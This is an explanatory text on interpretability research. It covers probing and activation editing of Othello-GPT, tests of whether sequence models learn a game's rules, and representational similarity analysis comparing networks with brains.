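To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. In the position above, it is black's turn, with nine legal moves: B3, B4, B5, B6, B7, C3, D3, E3 and F3. If D4 were black instead of white, C3 and D3 would be illegal because they would no longer trap anything. F4 would become legal because white's disc on E4 would lie between F4 and D4. If the network bases its predictions on the board, changing D4 to black in its activations should remove C3 and D3 from its predicted moves and add F4.

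The edit uses the nonlinear probe $p$. Let $B'$ be the board with the changed square and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of how far the probe's reading is from $B'$. The researchers adjusted the activation $x$ in small steps,

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size. Each step moves the 512 numbers in the direction that most quickly brings the probe's reading closer to $B'$. The weights of the network and the probe stay as they are.

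The team repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last because editing one layer was not enough. Later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original game, and in one example the next layer restored the disc's old color.

They scored each edit by comparing the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the network's $N$ most probable moves. Each illegal move among the network's $N$ counts as an error, and so does each legal move missing from them. In the example, $N$ is 8. If the network predicted perfectly before the edit and the edit did not change its predictions, it would make two or four errors, depending on which of the nine previously legal moves it ranked last.

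Over 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable in a real game, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per edit, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions scored against the same edited boards. Over another 1,000 edits that produced boards no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that an average of 0.12 is about six wrong moves per hundred edits.

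The team also edited each square and recorded how much the edit lowered the probability of the network's top-ranked move. In almost all cases, the squares whose edits lowered it were the ones that made the move legal. Unlike amnesic probing, these edits let the researchers predict a specific new set of moves, and the network's output almost always matched it.

### Mine, yours or empty

The nonlinear result was surprising, because a network's layers mostly compute weighted sums and could more easily use a board that is represented linearly. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes looking for a clue in individual neurons and finding one that seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colors were reversed. This pattern makes sense if the neuron tracks which discs belong to the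 player about to move, rather than which are black or white.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the network that Li and colleagues had trained, but relabeled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. With the old labels, their linear probes reached only 75% accuracy and their nonlinear probes 98.7%. With the new labels, a linear probe reached 99.6%. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that such probes also work on several variants of the game.

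A little algebra shows why the old labels defeated a linear probe. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be $+1$ on black's turn and $-1$ on white's. Writing the disc's color $c$ as $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white,

$$c = m \cdot s$$

A black disc that is never flipped has $m = +1, -1, +1, -1$ on successive turns, while $c$ stays at $+1$. No weighted sum of $m$ and $s$ can reproduce their product, for the same reason that no weighted sum could show whether two units differ in the earlier example. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, and Nanda suspects that the probes of Li and colleagues learned to do so.

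Both sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but the relabeling changed the conclusion about format. The original linear probes had failed because the network does not store their target variable in linear form, although it stores a closely related one that way. The related variable suits the task because the network predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each once the colors are swapped. A low linear score is thus evidence against a particular choice of labels, and a researcher who tries only the labels that come naturally to people may miss a simple representation.

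The new labels also made editing simpler. Instead of adjusting the activation in many small steps, Nanda and colleagues added one vector at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Here $d$ is the probe's direction for the desired label on the chosen square, and $\alpha$ sets how far to move along it. This is a form of steering. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the older method and 2.73 with no edit.

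The simpler edit is also better evidence because the probe fixes its direction and the researcher chooses only its strength. A procedure that can adjust 512 numbers freely might find a combination that just happens to work. Nanda and colleagues could also decode which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, which should undo the flip, reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. This effect was less complete than that of editing the disc's owner directly.

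### Floors, ceilings and headroom

It is still unclear how impressive any of these accuracies are. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is the score reachable from a simple summary of the input, and the ceiling is the score reachable from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom. If $T$ is the property to decode, $O$ the simple summary and $I$ the full input, then for a numerical property

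$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

Each is the highest $R^2$ that any predictor could achieve from that information. For labels such as "black" and "white", Garg uses accuracy instead. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

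$U$ is 0 when the probe does only as well as the simple summary, 1 when it does as well as the input allows, and negative when it does worse than the summary.

Neuroscientists have long used a related correction, the noise ceiling. A neuron responds slightly differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and no encoding model can predict the part of the response that varies at random. If 40% of the variance repeats from trial to trial, a model with an $R^2$ of 0.3 explains three quarters of the variance that any model could. Garg's ceiling depends instead on how much the input reveals about the property. In Othello the moves determine the board completely, so the ceiling is 1.

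The ceiling matters most when researchers test a network on unfamiliar data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, which requires working out how much the studies really differ. On a new kind of data, the $R^2$ for a quantity the networks need fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about that quantity. $U$ hardly changed (0.78 before and 0.82 after), although the drop in $R^2$ alone would have suggested that the representation had deteriorated.

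For Othello, the choice of floor does most of the work. Garg tried three summaries, none of which computes any flips:

- The position of the square and the number of moves so far give an accuracy of 0.62.
- Adding whether either player used the square in the last four moves, and how far it is from the latest one, gives 0.66.
- Adding who placed a disc on the square, and how long ago, gives 0.80.

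The last summary is the board as it would look if discs never flipped. In the example game, it would show C5 as black. Its accuracy is 0.80 largely because empty squares are easy to identify. On occupied squares alone, its accuracy is 0.64.

Garg then trained new probes on the activations of the original Othello-GPT and compared them with this floor:

| Probe | Accuracy | Floor | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
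| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.745 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 0.892 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe does worse than a predictor given a summary that ignores flipping, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. Garg's floor of 0.80 comes from a nonlinear predictor. A linear predictor given the same summary reaches 0.76, which makes the deficit smaller and raises $U$ to −0.07. The more accurate linear probe of Li and colleagues, at 79.6%, only about matches the floor of 0.80. The untrained network was too easy a comparison because it made 79.6% look like a modest gain from training, when a record of who placed each disc would have done as well.

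The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably too low, because Garg's probes were trained on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the original probes. Using the 98.3% from Li and colleagues with the same floor gives a $U$ of about 0.91, although more data might raise the floor too.

The mine/theirs result is the strongest of the three, and other comparisons support it. When Garg gave a linear probe both the placement summary and the activations, it reached 0.989 accuracy, compared with 0.808 from the summary alone. With black/white labels, adding the activations made no difference. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained their own Othello network and used the raw list of moves as the baseline. On a scale where 0 means guessing each square's most common state and 1 means no mistakes, a linear probe scored 0.792 on the moves and 0.975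 on the activations. The improvement is 88% of the headroom, close to Garg's 92% despite the different network and baseline.

The floor quantifies one condition in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, which is that an equally simple function must not be able to read the state from the raw input. The choice of summary is still a matter of judgment. A summary that roughly estimated flips would raise the floor and lower $U$.

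### What an edit can and cannot prove

The Othello edits are convincing partly because the procedure did not guarantee that they would work. The probes were trained only on boards, never on the network's predictions, yet pushing the activations along the probes' directions produced the right moves. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) warn that edits built from a separate probe may not match how the model makes its predictions. They instead adjust the activations, without a probe, until the model gives the desired output. That may be a better way to control a model, but it would be weaker evidence that a network represents a board, because the procedure directly targets the output that is supposed to confirm the representation.

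A more serious worry is that an edit may put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. The Othello edits change only the activations at the latest move. Those at earlier moves still reflect the original game, so the combination is unnatural even when a real game could produce the edited board. The network might then predict moves from the edited board through a pathway it doesn't use in ordinary games.

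Brodjian and colleagues found that edits to standard Othello work about equally well whether or not a game could reach the edited board. The method therefore works on unfamiliar boards, but the edited activations may still be abnormal. Two other observations make this less of a concern. An edit that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a different board. Nanda also found a neuron in the unedited network whose input weights seem to pick out an empty C0, an opponent's disc on D1 and the player's own disc on E2 (with columns numbered from zero). These squares lie on a diagonal, so this arrangement makes C0 a legal move. The network therefore seems to use the mine/yours directions in ordinary play, though one neuron is not enough evidence to tell how much it relies on them.

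Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer transformer on chess moves and used linear probes to erase the piece it was about to move. After the edit, the network gave an average of 89% of its probability to moves that were legal without that piece, compared with 41% without the edit. Edits with random vectors of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the direction of the edit mattered and not just its size.

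These edits were still imperfect, raising the probability the network gave to illegal moves from its normal 0.3% to 11%. Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones made the network output nonsense. Davis and colleagues also built edits from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Those edits scored about 41%, hardly better than no edit. Edits from ordinary probes succeeded in the same network, so the failure of one editing method is weak evidence that a network ignores the information being edited.

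In Othello-GPT, editing the board changes the predicted moves only in some layers. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own copies of the network and found that a linear probe reads the board with 99.5% accuracy in the last two layers. Editing the board there did not change the predicted moves, but editing it in the middle layers did. The network has probably already computed its moves by the last layers, so the board remains in the residual stream unused, much like the position signal in the two-unit network. Hazineh and colleagues also trained a single-layer network, which chose legal moves about 95% of the time and contained a linearly readable board, but editing that board had no effect.

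Brodjian and colleagues compared decoding and editing more systematically by changing the rules and training a new network for each version. They scored edits from −1, when the network's predictions still fit the original board, to +1, when they fit the edited one. In standard Othello, edits along the directions of a linear probe scored +0.82. In a version where discs never flip, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so each square always has the same color. A probe decoded this board perfectly from the trained network, but also from an untrained one and from the raw moves, so the trained network could not do better than either baseline. Edits scored −0.95, almost the same as making no edit. The network never needs to represent a disc's color separately from its square, because the square determines the color.

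In another version, discs again never flip, but a player may place one next to any disc of their own color, so legal moves still depend on color. A linear probe read the board almost perfectly, but edits along the probe's directions failed. The researchers then used an encoding model, which predicts the whole activation from the board, and overwrote the network's activation with the prediction. When they fitted this model to a single point in the game, its edits scored +0.86. The color information did affect the network's moves, but the probe had not found a direction that could change that information.

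An edit can also succeed without showing that the network stores the state in the form the researcher assumes. Brodjian and colleagues trained a similar transformer on an artificial world in which two discs drift across a plane and the network sees only a row of pixels. Linear probes recovered the discs' positions and velocities with an $R^2$ of 0.87, but edits along the probes' directions failed. Overwriting the activations with an encoding model's predictions did move the discs, but the overwritten values were closer to a half-finished picture of the next frame than to a set of coordinates.

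## Othello-GPT: testing its knowledge of the rules

Editing the board represented inside Othello-GPT changes the moves it predicts, so the network uses that representation. This does not show whether it has also learned the rules of Othello. *MetaOthello* divides the rules into a validation rule, which gives the legal moves on any board, and an update rule, which gives the new board after a move. A network might compute the right board through shortcuts that work in most games but fail in unusual ones.

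The obvious test is to count legal predictions, and Othello-GPT does very well. Garg found that its top predicted move was legal in 98.67% of positions even after a player had to miss a turn. This is impressive because the list of moves does not mark missed turns, so the network has to infer that one of the players could not move.

### Why legal predictions can mislead

A high share of legal predictions can come from a model that knows nothing about the state of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show this with a version of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is already full. Now take a model that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7. On a board 1,000 rows tall, it predicts a legal move in over 99% of states.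 Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states with no full column is

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

On an ordinary six-row board the share would be $(6/7)^7$, or about 34%, so the example needs a very tall board. But the same thing can happen wherever different states allow mostly the same next steps.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model has fully recovered the rules if, in every state, it gives some probability to every legal move and none to any illegal one. But a model can come very close to meeting this standard and still be far from recovering the rules.

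### Compression and distinction

They instead look further ahead than one move. They treat a game as a finite set of states with rules for getting from one to another. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about such systems, implies that for any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one and not from the other. That sequence may be long, so checking only the next move can miss the difference.

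The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after different sequences that lead to the same state. In Othello, for example, the openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 lead to the same board, on which white has two legal moves, C4 and E6. A model that has learned the game should allow the same continuations after both openings, through to the end of the game. The distinction test checks whether a model tells different states apart. For example, F5 is legal after C5, C6, E3 but not after C5, C6, D6, so a model should allow it only after the first opening.

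To score the tests, let $L(q)$ be the set of continuations that the rules allow from state $q$, and $M(s)$ the set that the model allows after history $s$. Take two states $q_1$ and $q_2$ with histories $s_1$ and $s_2$. The true boundary $B$ contains the shortest continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$. The model's boundary $\hat{B}$ contains the shortest ones that the model allows after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Then

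$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (M(s_1) \setminus M(s_2))|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{B} \cap (L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2))|}{|\hat{B}|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences between two histories' continuations that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of differences in the model's output that are real. In the compression test, both histories lead to the same state, so there are no real differences. Precision is therefore 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both histories and 0 otherwise.

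The researchers counted a move as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1%, and they sampled 30 continuations instead of checking them all. They tested the familiar Othello-GPT network, which was trained on random legal games, and another network from the same team that was trained on championship games.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
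| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games passes the compression test almost perfectly. The network trained on championship games fails it on essentially every board, though it did about as well as the other network on the older tests, which count how many predicted moves are legal and check whether the board can be decoded from the network.

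Its score of 0.00 is probably too harsh, though. The test boards came from random games, which are very different from championship games. Strong players also avoid bad moves, so a network that predicts their play well will give many legal moves a probability below 1%. A slight change in probability can then push a move across that threshold, and one such move in 30 continuations is enough to fail. Earlier moves may even be relevant to the prediction, since a player who opened badly is more likely to blunder later.

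Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues is easier to interpret because it counts only illegal moves. They let each network play whole games but sometimes replaced its chosen move with another legal one. Without replacements, every game was legal. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal move, only 66% of the championship network's games stayed legal, and at 10% only 5% did. At the 1% rate, about 45% of 60-move games would contain a replacement, so the network made an illegal move in roughly three in four of those games. The network trained on random games still played 97% of its games legally when they replaced half of its moves with the legal move it ranked lowest.

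The championship network therefore follows the rules only in games much like those it learned from. Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly and contain a decodable board even though it is probably memorizing the statistics of familiar games. The network trained on random games may do so much better because those games cover a much wider range of positions.

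All these tests measure only outputs, so a large enough lookup table would pass them without containing a world model as Li and colleagues define one. To find out how Othello-GPT applies the rules, researchers had to study its internal parts.

### Rules in single neurons

Each layer of Othello-GPT contains 2,048 neurons. In 2024, researchers worked out what some of these neurons compute and concluded that the network probably relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of small rules that each concern a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extends that work and describes an example from it, a neuron in the second layer. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of the board toward B4, C4 and D4 holding that player's discs.

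This rule is often right, because a disc on A4 can trap the discs below it. But if A4 was legal because of a line along its row, the discs in column 4 may not have flipped, and the rule can be wrong. The final board is still about 99% accurate, so other parts of the network must correct such mistakes.

The network's design makes some shortcuts hard to avoid. A person can replay a game by updating the board after every move, up to 59 times in a row. Othello-GPT has only eight layers and processes the moves in parallel. Once it has worked out the board after an early move, it has few layers left to use that result for later moves.

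Singh and colleagues searched for rules automatically by fitting an encoding model to every neuron, as one would for a place cell. Each encoding model is a decision tree, fitted on 6,000 games, that predicts the neuron's activity from 320 yes-or-no features. These features record whether each of the 64 squares is mine, yours or empty, where the last disc went, and which discs have just flipped. Each prediction uses at most four features, checked in sequence.

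A path through a tree can be read as a rule, like the one for the neuron Nanda found by hand, which detects a diagonal that makes C0 legal. Trees predicted activity better than weighted sums of the same features. This makes sense because a diagonal makes a move legal only if all its conditions hold, while a weighted sum adds each condition separately.

In layer 5 (the sixth, because numbering starts at zero), the trees reached an $R^2$ above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. The other neurons may depend on rules too long to express in four questions, or on no compact rule at all.

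Singh and colleagues tested whether the network uses these neurons as the trees suggest. They replaced each well-predicted neuron's activity with its tree's output, and the network's legal-move accuracy stayed high. Accuracy fell sharply when they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activity. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

A finer experiment tested individual rules. For each playable square, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They set the neurons matching one pattern to zero, then compared positions that contained only that pattern with positions that contained only the other. These are the results for the 48 squares that do not border the central four:

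| Effect on the probability of the legal move | Positions with the targeted pattern | Positions with the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Share falling below 10% of the original | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Share falling below 1% of the original | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The tenfold difference in the last row is good evidence that these neurons do what their trees describe, but they clearly don't work alone. In about two thirds of the targeted positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and the network still ranked legal moves above illegal ones almost every time. The effect was weaker around the center, perhaps because neurons there serve several patterns at once. Singh and colleagues also point to work by Maar in 2025 on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board. These circuits do not follow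 local rules, and decision trees for single neurons would miss them.

### Learning new tasks from a few examples

A network that has learned to represent Othello games as boards should easily learn new facts about boards. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) base a test on this idea, which they call an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favor one way of filling in what its examples leave open. The test looks for that tendency in the answers a network gives after a little extra training, and does not decode activations.

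The researchers assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network briefly on 100 labeled positions, and recorded its answers $\hat{m}(x)$ for other positions. They did this for 100 different labelings and computed two scores:

$$R = P\big(\hat{m}(x_i) = \hat{m}(x_j) \mid \text{same board}\big), \qquad D = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}(x_i) = \hat{m}(x_j) \mid \text{different boards}\big)$$

They then rescaled both scores so that a perfect model would score 1 and an uninformative model would score 0. If the network bases its answers on the board, it should always give the same answer for two histories that reach the same board, and its answers for histories that reach different boards should match only by chance.

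A transformer trained on Othello scored $R = 0.70$, no better than the 0.71 of an untrained one given the same brief exercise. Its $D$ was 0.62, compared with 0.84 for the untrained network. Learning to predict moves had made the network more likely to give the same answer for different boards, even though its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the network groups boards by the moves they allow, since its original task required nothing more. To test this, they calculated $D$ separately for two kinds of pairs. Pairs of different boards with the same legal moves scored 0.46, and pairs with different legal moves scored 0.63, so the network confused boards more often when they had the same legal moves. They also trained networks to output the board itself. Mamba, a network that isn't a transformer, often got some squares wrong but still produced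 a board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a network that represents the board square by square. Such a network would tend to give similar answers for similar boards, and boards that allow the same moves probably have more discs in common. The random labels penalize this tendency, because two boards that differ by one disc get labels no more alike than two that share almost no discs. The test also used only the first ten moves of the game, in different orders, so it provides little evidence about how networks handle full boards.

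Earlier training helps a lot when the new task depends more naturally on the discs. The same researchers trained networks to say which color has more discs on the board. The transformer that had already learned Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. The figures were 96.5% and 85.5% when the task was to say whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half. These results are hard to explain if the network has learned only sets of legal moves. The random-label test shows that Othello training does not make networks treat each board as a separate item, but a network can have a usable representation of the board without doing that.

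### Looking for illegal moves in the activations

Cao and colleagues sort illegal moves into three classes: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square without trapping anything, and making a move that only the opponent could make. The 7.1% that they report for illegal moves late in the game needs a qualification. Their main text presents it as the probability for the next move, but their appendix defines it as a running total,

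$$1 - \prod_{i \le t} (1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves at move $i$. On that definition, 7.1% is the chance of at least one illegal move so far, and the chance at any single move is much smaller. When the researchers drew 1,000 whole games from the network's own probabilities, 11.5% contained an illegal move, which works out at roughly one move in 500. That is a low rate, but a short program that knew the rules would make no errors at all.

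To test whether Othello-GPT's activations differ when a move breaks the rules, researchers took real games and replaced one move with an illegal one. A linear probe on the activation at that move distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that also classified the kind of violation was 78% accurate and did worst on moves to occupied squares.

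They also built a detector that needs no labeled violations. It measures how far the activation $z_t$ moves from one turn to the next,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

and compares the result with what is normal at that point in legal games. Steps that are shorter than usual count as suspicious, and the detector looks for a change between the four steps before the move and the four that begin with it. Its AUROC was 0.68 overall, 0.76 for moves that trap nothing and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. Measuring the step in the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall figure to about 0.75. At the threshold that balanced its errors best, the basic detector caught 66% of the illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of the legal ones.

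These results are correlational, and Cao and colleagues leave causal claims to later work. It is also unclear whether the probe and the detector respond to illegality itself. Every legal move in Othello flips at least one disc, and Nanda and colleagues showed that flips are linearly decodable. An illegal move might therefore stand out only because it flips nothing, which could also explain the shorter step. Inserted violations are also weak evidence about the network's own mistakes. If the network chooses an illegal move because it has the board wrong, its activations may resemble those for a legal move.

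The same study has more direct evidence about the update rule. The researchers collected 1,000 moves that each flip exactly one disc, and compared each with another legal move from the same position that does not flip that disc. A probe's reading of who owned the disc differed between the two moves by about 14 on a log-odds scale, which is close to the difference between certainty about one owner and certainty about the other. The network had the same history up to the last move, so that move alone caused the change.

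### Do local rules replace a world model?

The bag of heuristics is an alternative to a world model only if its rules work without a board, as would a rule that led straight from "C5 and C6 have been played" to "D6 is likely". The neurons that detect legal lines seem to work differently. Their decision trees take the contents of squares as input, and Singh and colleagues got similar results when they used the board decoded from the network's own activations instead of the true one. Editing that board also changes the predicted moves. These neurons therefore appear to apply the validation rule to a board that the network has already computed.

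A list of local rules can even state the validation rule completely. A move is legal if it traps discs along at least one line. The 60 playable squares have 960 possible lines between them, counting each direction and length separately, and a network with a reliable detector for each would never misjudge a move. Sudoku's rules are also local, since each constrains a single row, column or box. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found that a transformer trained on Sudoku represents those rules through separate local checks. It is reasonable to say that this network knows the rules, even though it checks them one by one.

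Some of the neurons that build the board use shortcuts that are only usually right, yet the network can learn whichever update rule its training games follow. *MetaOthello* trained networks on a variant in which only the outermost two trapped discs flip, and on another in which trapped discs disappear and a move only has to be next to one of the player's own discs. On a scale from 0 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect match with the true probabilities, they scored 0.988 and 0.997, compared with 0.995 for standard Othello. Networks trained on two games at once represented both boards along much the same directions. A mechanism in the middle layers tracked which game was being played, and steering it changed which rules the network applied to the same list of moves. This is stronger evidence that the network knows the rules than any decoding result, because the intervention changed the rules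 themselves and not just a disc. The result also fits the advice in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) to look for several complementary strategies instead of one self-contained model.

A list of local rules lacks generality. Someone who has learned Othello can play it on a ten-by-ten board, but a network with a separate detector for each line has no detector for a line that was absent from its training data. Othello-GPT's makers left every game that opens with C5 out of training, but this experiment does not settle whether the network is limited in this way, because the same lines appear in games with other openings. A better test would leave out every game in which one particular line makes a move legal, then check whether the network still treats that move as legal when the line appears.

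## Representational similarity analysis and what equal scores hide

Each Othello probe tests for a property that a researcher chose beforehand, such as who owns a square. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't require choosing a property. It checks whether pairs of items, such as towns or photographs, that are alike in one system are also alike in another. The other system can be a second network, a brain, or a table of facts such as the distances between towns. With a table of facts, RSA directly tests for structural correspondence, because it compares relations among activations with relations in the world.

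### From activations to a score

Researchers first give the network each item and record the activation at one layer. For every pair of items they then compute a dissimilarity, often

$$D_{ij} = 1 - r(x_i, x_j)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two activations and $r$ is the correlation between them across units. If three units have activity 1, 2, 3 for one town and 1, 3, 2 for another, the correlation is 0.5 and so is the dissimilarity. Activity of 2, 4, 6 would have a dissimilarity of 0 from 1, 2, 3, since correlation ignores overall strength. The values for all pairs form a representational dissimilarity matrix.

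The same steps give a matrix for the other system. The RSA score is the correlation between the two matrices, counting each pair once:

$$\text{RSA}(X, Y) = \rho(D^X, D^Y)$$

*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* uses this formula to compare brain regions with the layers of networks. Neuroimaging studies commonly use Spearman's rank correlation for the last step, according to *The topology of representational geometry*. This correlation depends only on how the pairs rank from most to least similar.

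Suppose four towns stand along a straight road, A at km 0, B at km 1, C at km 3 and D at km 7, and a network's activations give these dissimilarities:

| Pair | Distance (km) | Rank | Dissimilarity in the network | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| AC | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| AD | 7 | 6 | 0.9 | 6 |
| BC | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| BD | 6 | 5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| CD | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |

The ranks agree for every pair, so the rank correlation is 1, but the network's dissimilarities are not proportional to the road distances. Town D is seven times as far from A as B is, but nine times as dissimilar. The road distances from A to B and from B to C add up to the distance from A to C, whereas the network's dissimilarities for the first two pairs add up to 0.3 and its dissimilarity between A and C is 0.4.

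A mirror image would also score 1. If the network placed the towns at km 7, 6, 4 and 0, each pair would stay the same distance apart. A linear decoder wouldn't detect the flip either, as with the image-flipping glasses. Only the network's behavior could show whether it treats the road as running the wrong way.

With only four towns, a perfect score could also be luck, because one of the 24 ways to assign the four activations to the towns produces it. Real studies reduce this risk by using many more items. For example, 96 photographs give 4,560 pairs to compare.

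### From monkey brains to color words

In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed comparing one set of similarities with another. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues turned the idea into a general method for brain data in 2008. They compared fMRI scans of people with electrode recordings from monkeys that had seen the same set of more than 90 photographs. Both measured activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. The two species' similarity matrices matched closely, as Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) recount in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. In both species, activity differed more between animate and inanimate things than between, say, human faces and human bodies.

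Comparing the activity directly would have required a rule for matching each human voxel with particular monkey neurons. *Representational geometry* points out that RSA avoids this because both matrices refer to the same photographs. Researchers can also reuse a matrix in new comparisons. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* compared the human and monkey matrices from 2008 with a new one based on 16 people's judgments of how similar the objects were.

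In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues applied RSA to language models and color. They compared how models such as BERT represent color words with the positions of those colors in CIELAB, a color space in which distance approximates how different two colors look. They found significant agreement, stronger for warm colors than for cool. The models had learned only from text, so this was early evidence that relations among words inside a model can resemble relations in human perception.

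The result does not show where the match comes from. The differences between colors partly followed how people use the color words, such as how strongly each word is tied to particular neighbors in a sentence. This fits Williams's suggestion that such a match may be a by-product of word statistics.

### Centered kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers often use a related score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks in 2019. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two systems, with a row for each item and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average. The linear version is

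$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly the units of one system vary with the units of the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Comparing two matrices of similarities between items gives the same number, so CKA is a close relative of RSA. Unlike a rank correlation, it takes account of how large the similarities are.

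The score can be high despite large errors. Suppose a single unit places the four towns at 0, 1, 4 and 20. The gap between C and D is then 16 times the gap between A and B, when it should be four times. All the distances keep their order, so RSA with plain distances gives 1, and CKA gives 0.95.

### Confounded test items

A confound can mislead RSA if it reproduces the whole pattern of similarities among the items. This seems much less likely than a confound coinciding with the labels, which is enough to mislead a decoder, but Dujmović and colleagues give an example. One system responds only to how surfaces reflect light and another only to shape. If the test items include glossy balloons, light bulbs and dogs, both systems will represent the balloons and bulbs as similar and the dogs as different, so their matrices will agree.

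The researchers then deliberately created such a confound. They trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and another on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. They chose the positions so that distances between the pixels mirrored the dissimilarities in the ordinary network. The second network relied entirely on the pixel, with perfect accuracy when it was present and near-chance accuracy when it was absent. Yet on images that contained the pixel, its RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the positions did not mirror the ordinary network's dissimilarities.

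In a similar test with brain data, a network that relied on a small planted patch matched recordings from monkey IT cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did.

Natural photographs don't contain pixels placed to imitate a monkey's brain, so the researchers ran a further experiment in which they chose the pixel positions from the category hierarchy alone. They put the pixels for animate things near each other and far from those for inanimate things, and grouped faces and bodies in the same way. The resulting network matched human IT cortex as well as an ordinary network did. Color and texture in real photographs plausibly follow the same hierarchy. Dujmović and colleagues did not show that a confound explains any published match, but their results make a high score on a standard image set weak evidence that two systems recognize objects in the same way.

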